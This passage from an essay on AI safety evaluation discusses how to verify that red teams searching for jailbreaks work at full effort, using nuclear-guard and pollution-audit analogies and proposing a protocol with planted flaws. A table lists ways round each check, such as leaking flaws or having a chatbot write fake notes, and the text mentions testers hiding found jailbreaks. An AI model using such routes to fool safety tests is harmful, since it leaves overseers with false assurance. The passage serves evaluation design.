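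A Wackenhut team that defeated Wackenhut guards could embarrass its employer and perhaps cause it to lose a contract. GAO told Congress that the arrangement raised questions about the attackers' independence, though it didn't accuse them of holding back. The plants' regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, replied that its own staff planned and judged the exercises. The commission required the attack force to be separate from the plants' guards and didn't let anyone attack the plant where they worked. In 2005 Congress ordered the commission to run the exercises at least every three years and to mitigate conflicts of interest.

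These rules address an individual attacker's reluctance to embarrass colleagues, but they do less about a company's reluctance to embarrass a client, since every attacker still worked for Wackenhut.

Another test involving the company's guards had already gone wrong at Y-12, a government nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. The Department of Energy's inspector general reported in January 2004 that two guards had seen computer simulations of the mock attacks shortly before a test in 2003, and he considered the results unreliable. The plant's manager had become suspicious because the guards did better than computer modelling had predicted. The result would have been misleading however hard the attackers tried, because some defenders knew what was coming. An AI developer that reads its red team's notes during a test and quietly blocks each idea would have the same advantage.

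The manager's suspicion also suggests an easy precaution for AI tests. An organiser could ask independent experts to predict the number of breaks before testing starts, and investigate if testers find far fewer than predicted.

Changing who chooses and pays the testers might help more. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. In an experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could assign the red teams. But rechecking would be much harder, because the only direct way to recheck a failed search for jailbreaks is to search again.

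### Automated attackers as a minimum

A program doesn't get bored or have a client to please, and its computing use leaves records that an auditor can check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, the search would cost just over $1 million.

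That is a large amount of work, and in principle it can be verified, but it is still nominal effort. A badly designed program can use 80 chip-years on useless attempts. The random search that Timm and colleagues ran wasted attempts on techniques that made no difference or made attacks less successful, while their experts concentrated on a few that worked. The two approaches could have had the same budget and very different effort fractions.

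A developer can check for this by running the program against a system with known weaknesses. If it fails there too, the program is probably at fault. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar check. OpenAI tested the new model with prompts that attacking programs had generated to break its earlier models. The earlier models refused less often, so the attacks clearly worked on them. But the comparison favors GPT-6 Astra, because nobody had tailored the prompts to it.

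OpenAI used some attackers that had played no part in the model's safety training, because the model might have learned to resist only the attackers it had already met. The company also ran attackers that adapt to the model's answers. It reported how well the model held up as they got more attempts, counting the model as passing only if it resisted every attempt.

This is a much better way to report a result than an average per attempt. In a separate test of prompt injections, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That looks like a small gain, but if attempts were independent, the chance of resisting 100 in a row would have risen from about 2% to 81%. Even at the higher rate, the chance of resisting 1,000 in a row would be only 12%, so that rate should also be reported with a number of attempts.

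Timm and colleagues describe their test as a minimum standard. A model that fails it is easy to break, while a model that passes may still be vulnerable to better attacks. Their program found universal jailbreaks at an average cost of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Showing that human testers were motivated would not make a model secure against such attacks.

People still have to test systems that withstand an automated attack. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, human attackers succeeded in scenarios where the automated attack had failed. Running an automated attack first would at least reserve expensive human hours for problems it can't solve.

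### A worked protocol

Suppose a developer claims that skilled people with ordinary customer access need more than 100 effective hours, on average, to find a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, testers must find none in 300 effective hours to support this claim with 95% confidence. An outside body hires three independent teams of four, and each person works 50 hours, for a total of 600 nominal hours. It then needs evidence that at least half of those hours were effective.

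Each team attacks its own test copy of the system, which contains ten planted flaws. In earlier trials under close observation, testers working at full effort took an average of 100 hours to find any particular flaw of this kind. A team that puts in x effective hours therefore has a chance of 1 − exp(−x/100) of finding each one. The organiser decides in advance that the teams have to find at least 24 of the 30:

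| Effort fraction | Effective hours in total | Planted flaws the teams should find | Chance of finding at least 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 26 | 90% |
| 0.75 | 450 | 23 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 300 | 19 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 150 | 12 | Almost none |

Teams that put in 300 effective hours or fewer have at most a 4% chance of passing, so a pass is a real guarantee of effort. However, teams working at 75% effort, which would satisfy most employers, fail about half the time. Increasing the nominal hours would make these unfair failures less likely.

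Testers earn $100 an hour, plus $50 for each hour of search they document by writing down what they tried and why. Experts check a random sample of the notes. Finding a planted flaw earns $3,000, and finding a real universal jailbreak earns $35,000. Testers can't tell which kind they are looking for, so the larger prize motivates the whole search.

At full effort, the wages would come to $90,000 and the rewards for planted flaws to about $78,000. If the earlier trials took another 600 hours at the same wage, the total would be about $258,000, not counting the cost of building the flaws or any reward for a real jailbreak. That total is less than the prize pool for Gray Swan's contest.

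| Part of the protocol | Gap it closes | Main cost | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim stated in advance | The developer can fit the claim to the result | The developer may have to announce a failure | Choose a claim too narrow to matter |
| Independent teams | Testers may want to please the developer | An outside body has to recruit and pay them | Offer the testers other work later |
| Planted flaws | Idle testers make a system look strong | Someone has to build and calibrate them | Leak them, or make them too easy |
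| Pay for documented search as well as success | Testers stop when they doubt they can win | Experts have to read the notes | Have a chatbot write convincing notes |
| Logged hours | Nominal hours may be guesses | Testers lose privacy, and some refuse to join | Run a script to fill the log |
| Stopping rule | The organiser can stop or repeat the test when it suits | Testing continues even when the result seems clear | Hold an unofficial trial first |
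| Published results | Outsiders can't check the argument | Staff have to remove dangerous details | Remove inconvenient details as well |

The stopping rule is that every team completes its 200 hours. If anyone finds a real universal jailbreak, the organiser publishes that fact, the developer repairs the system, and a new test starts from zero. Every test must be published, including failures. A system that breaks on average once per 100 effective hours has a 5% chance of surviving 300, so a developer that ran ten such tests and published only the best would have a 40% chance of at least one clean result.

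A tester could still find a real jailbreak and withhold it to sell to someone who pays more. The planted flaws wouldn't reveal this, because the tester would report those. But the tester has to try the attack on the organiser's copy to know that it works, so the organiser can search the logs for harmful answers that nobody reported. This search fails if the tester stops just short of a complete attack and finishes it on the public version after release.

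The protocol's least reliable number is the 100 hours it takes to find a planted flaw, because that estimate depends on how hard people worked in the earlier trials. If their effort fraction was only 0.5, the flaws take 50 hours of full effort to find, and 24 finds would guarantee about 150 effective hours instead of 300. The organiser can reduce this error by paying a small group of trial participants very well and watching them in person, which is affordable for a few people over a few weeks but not for every red team.
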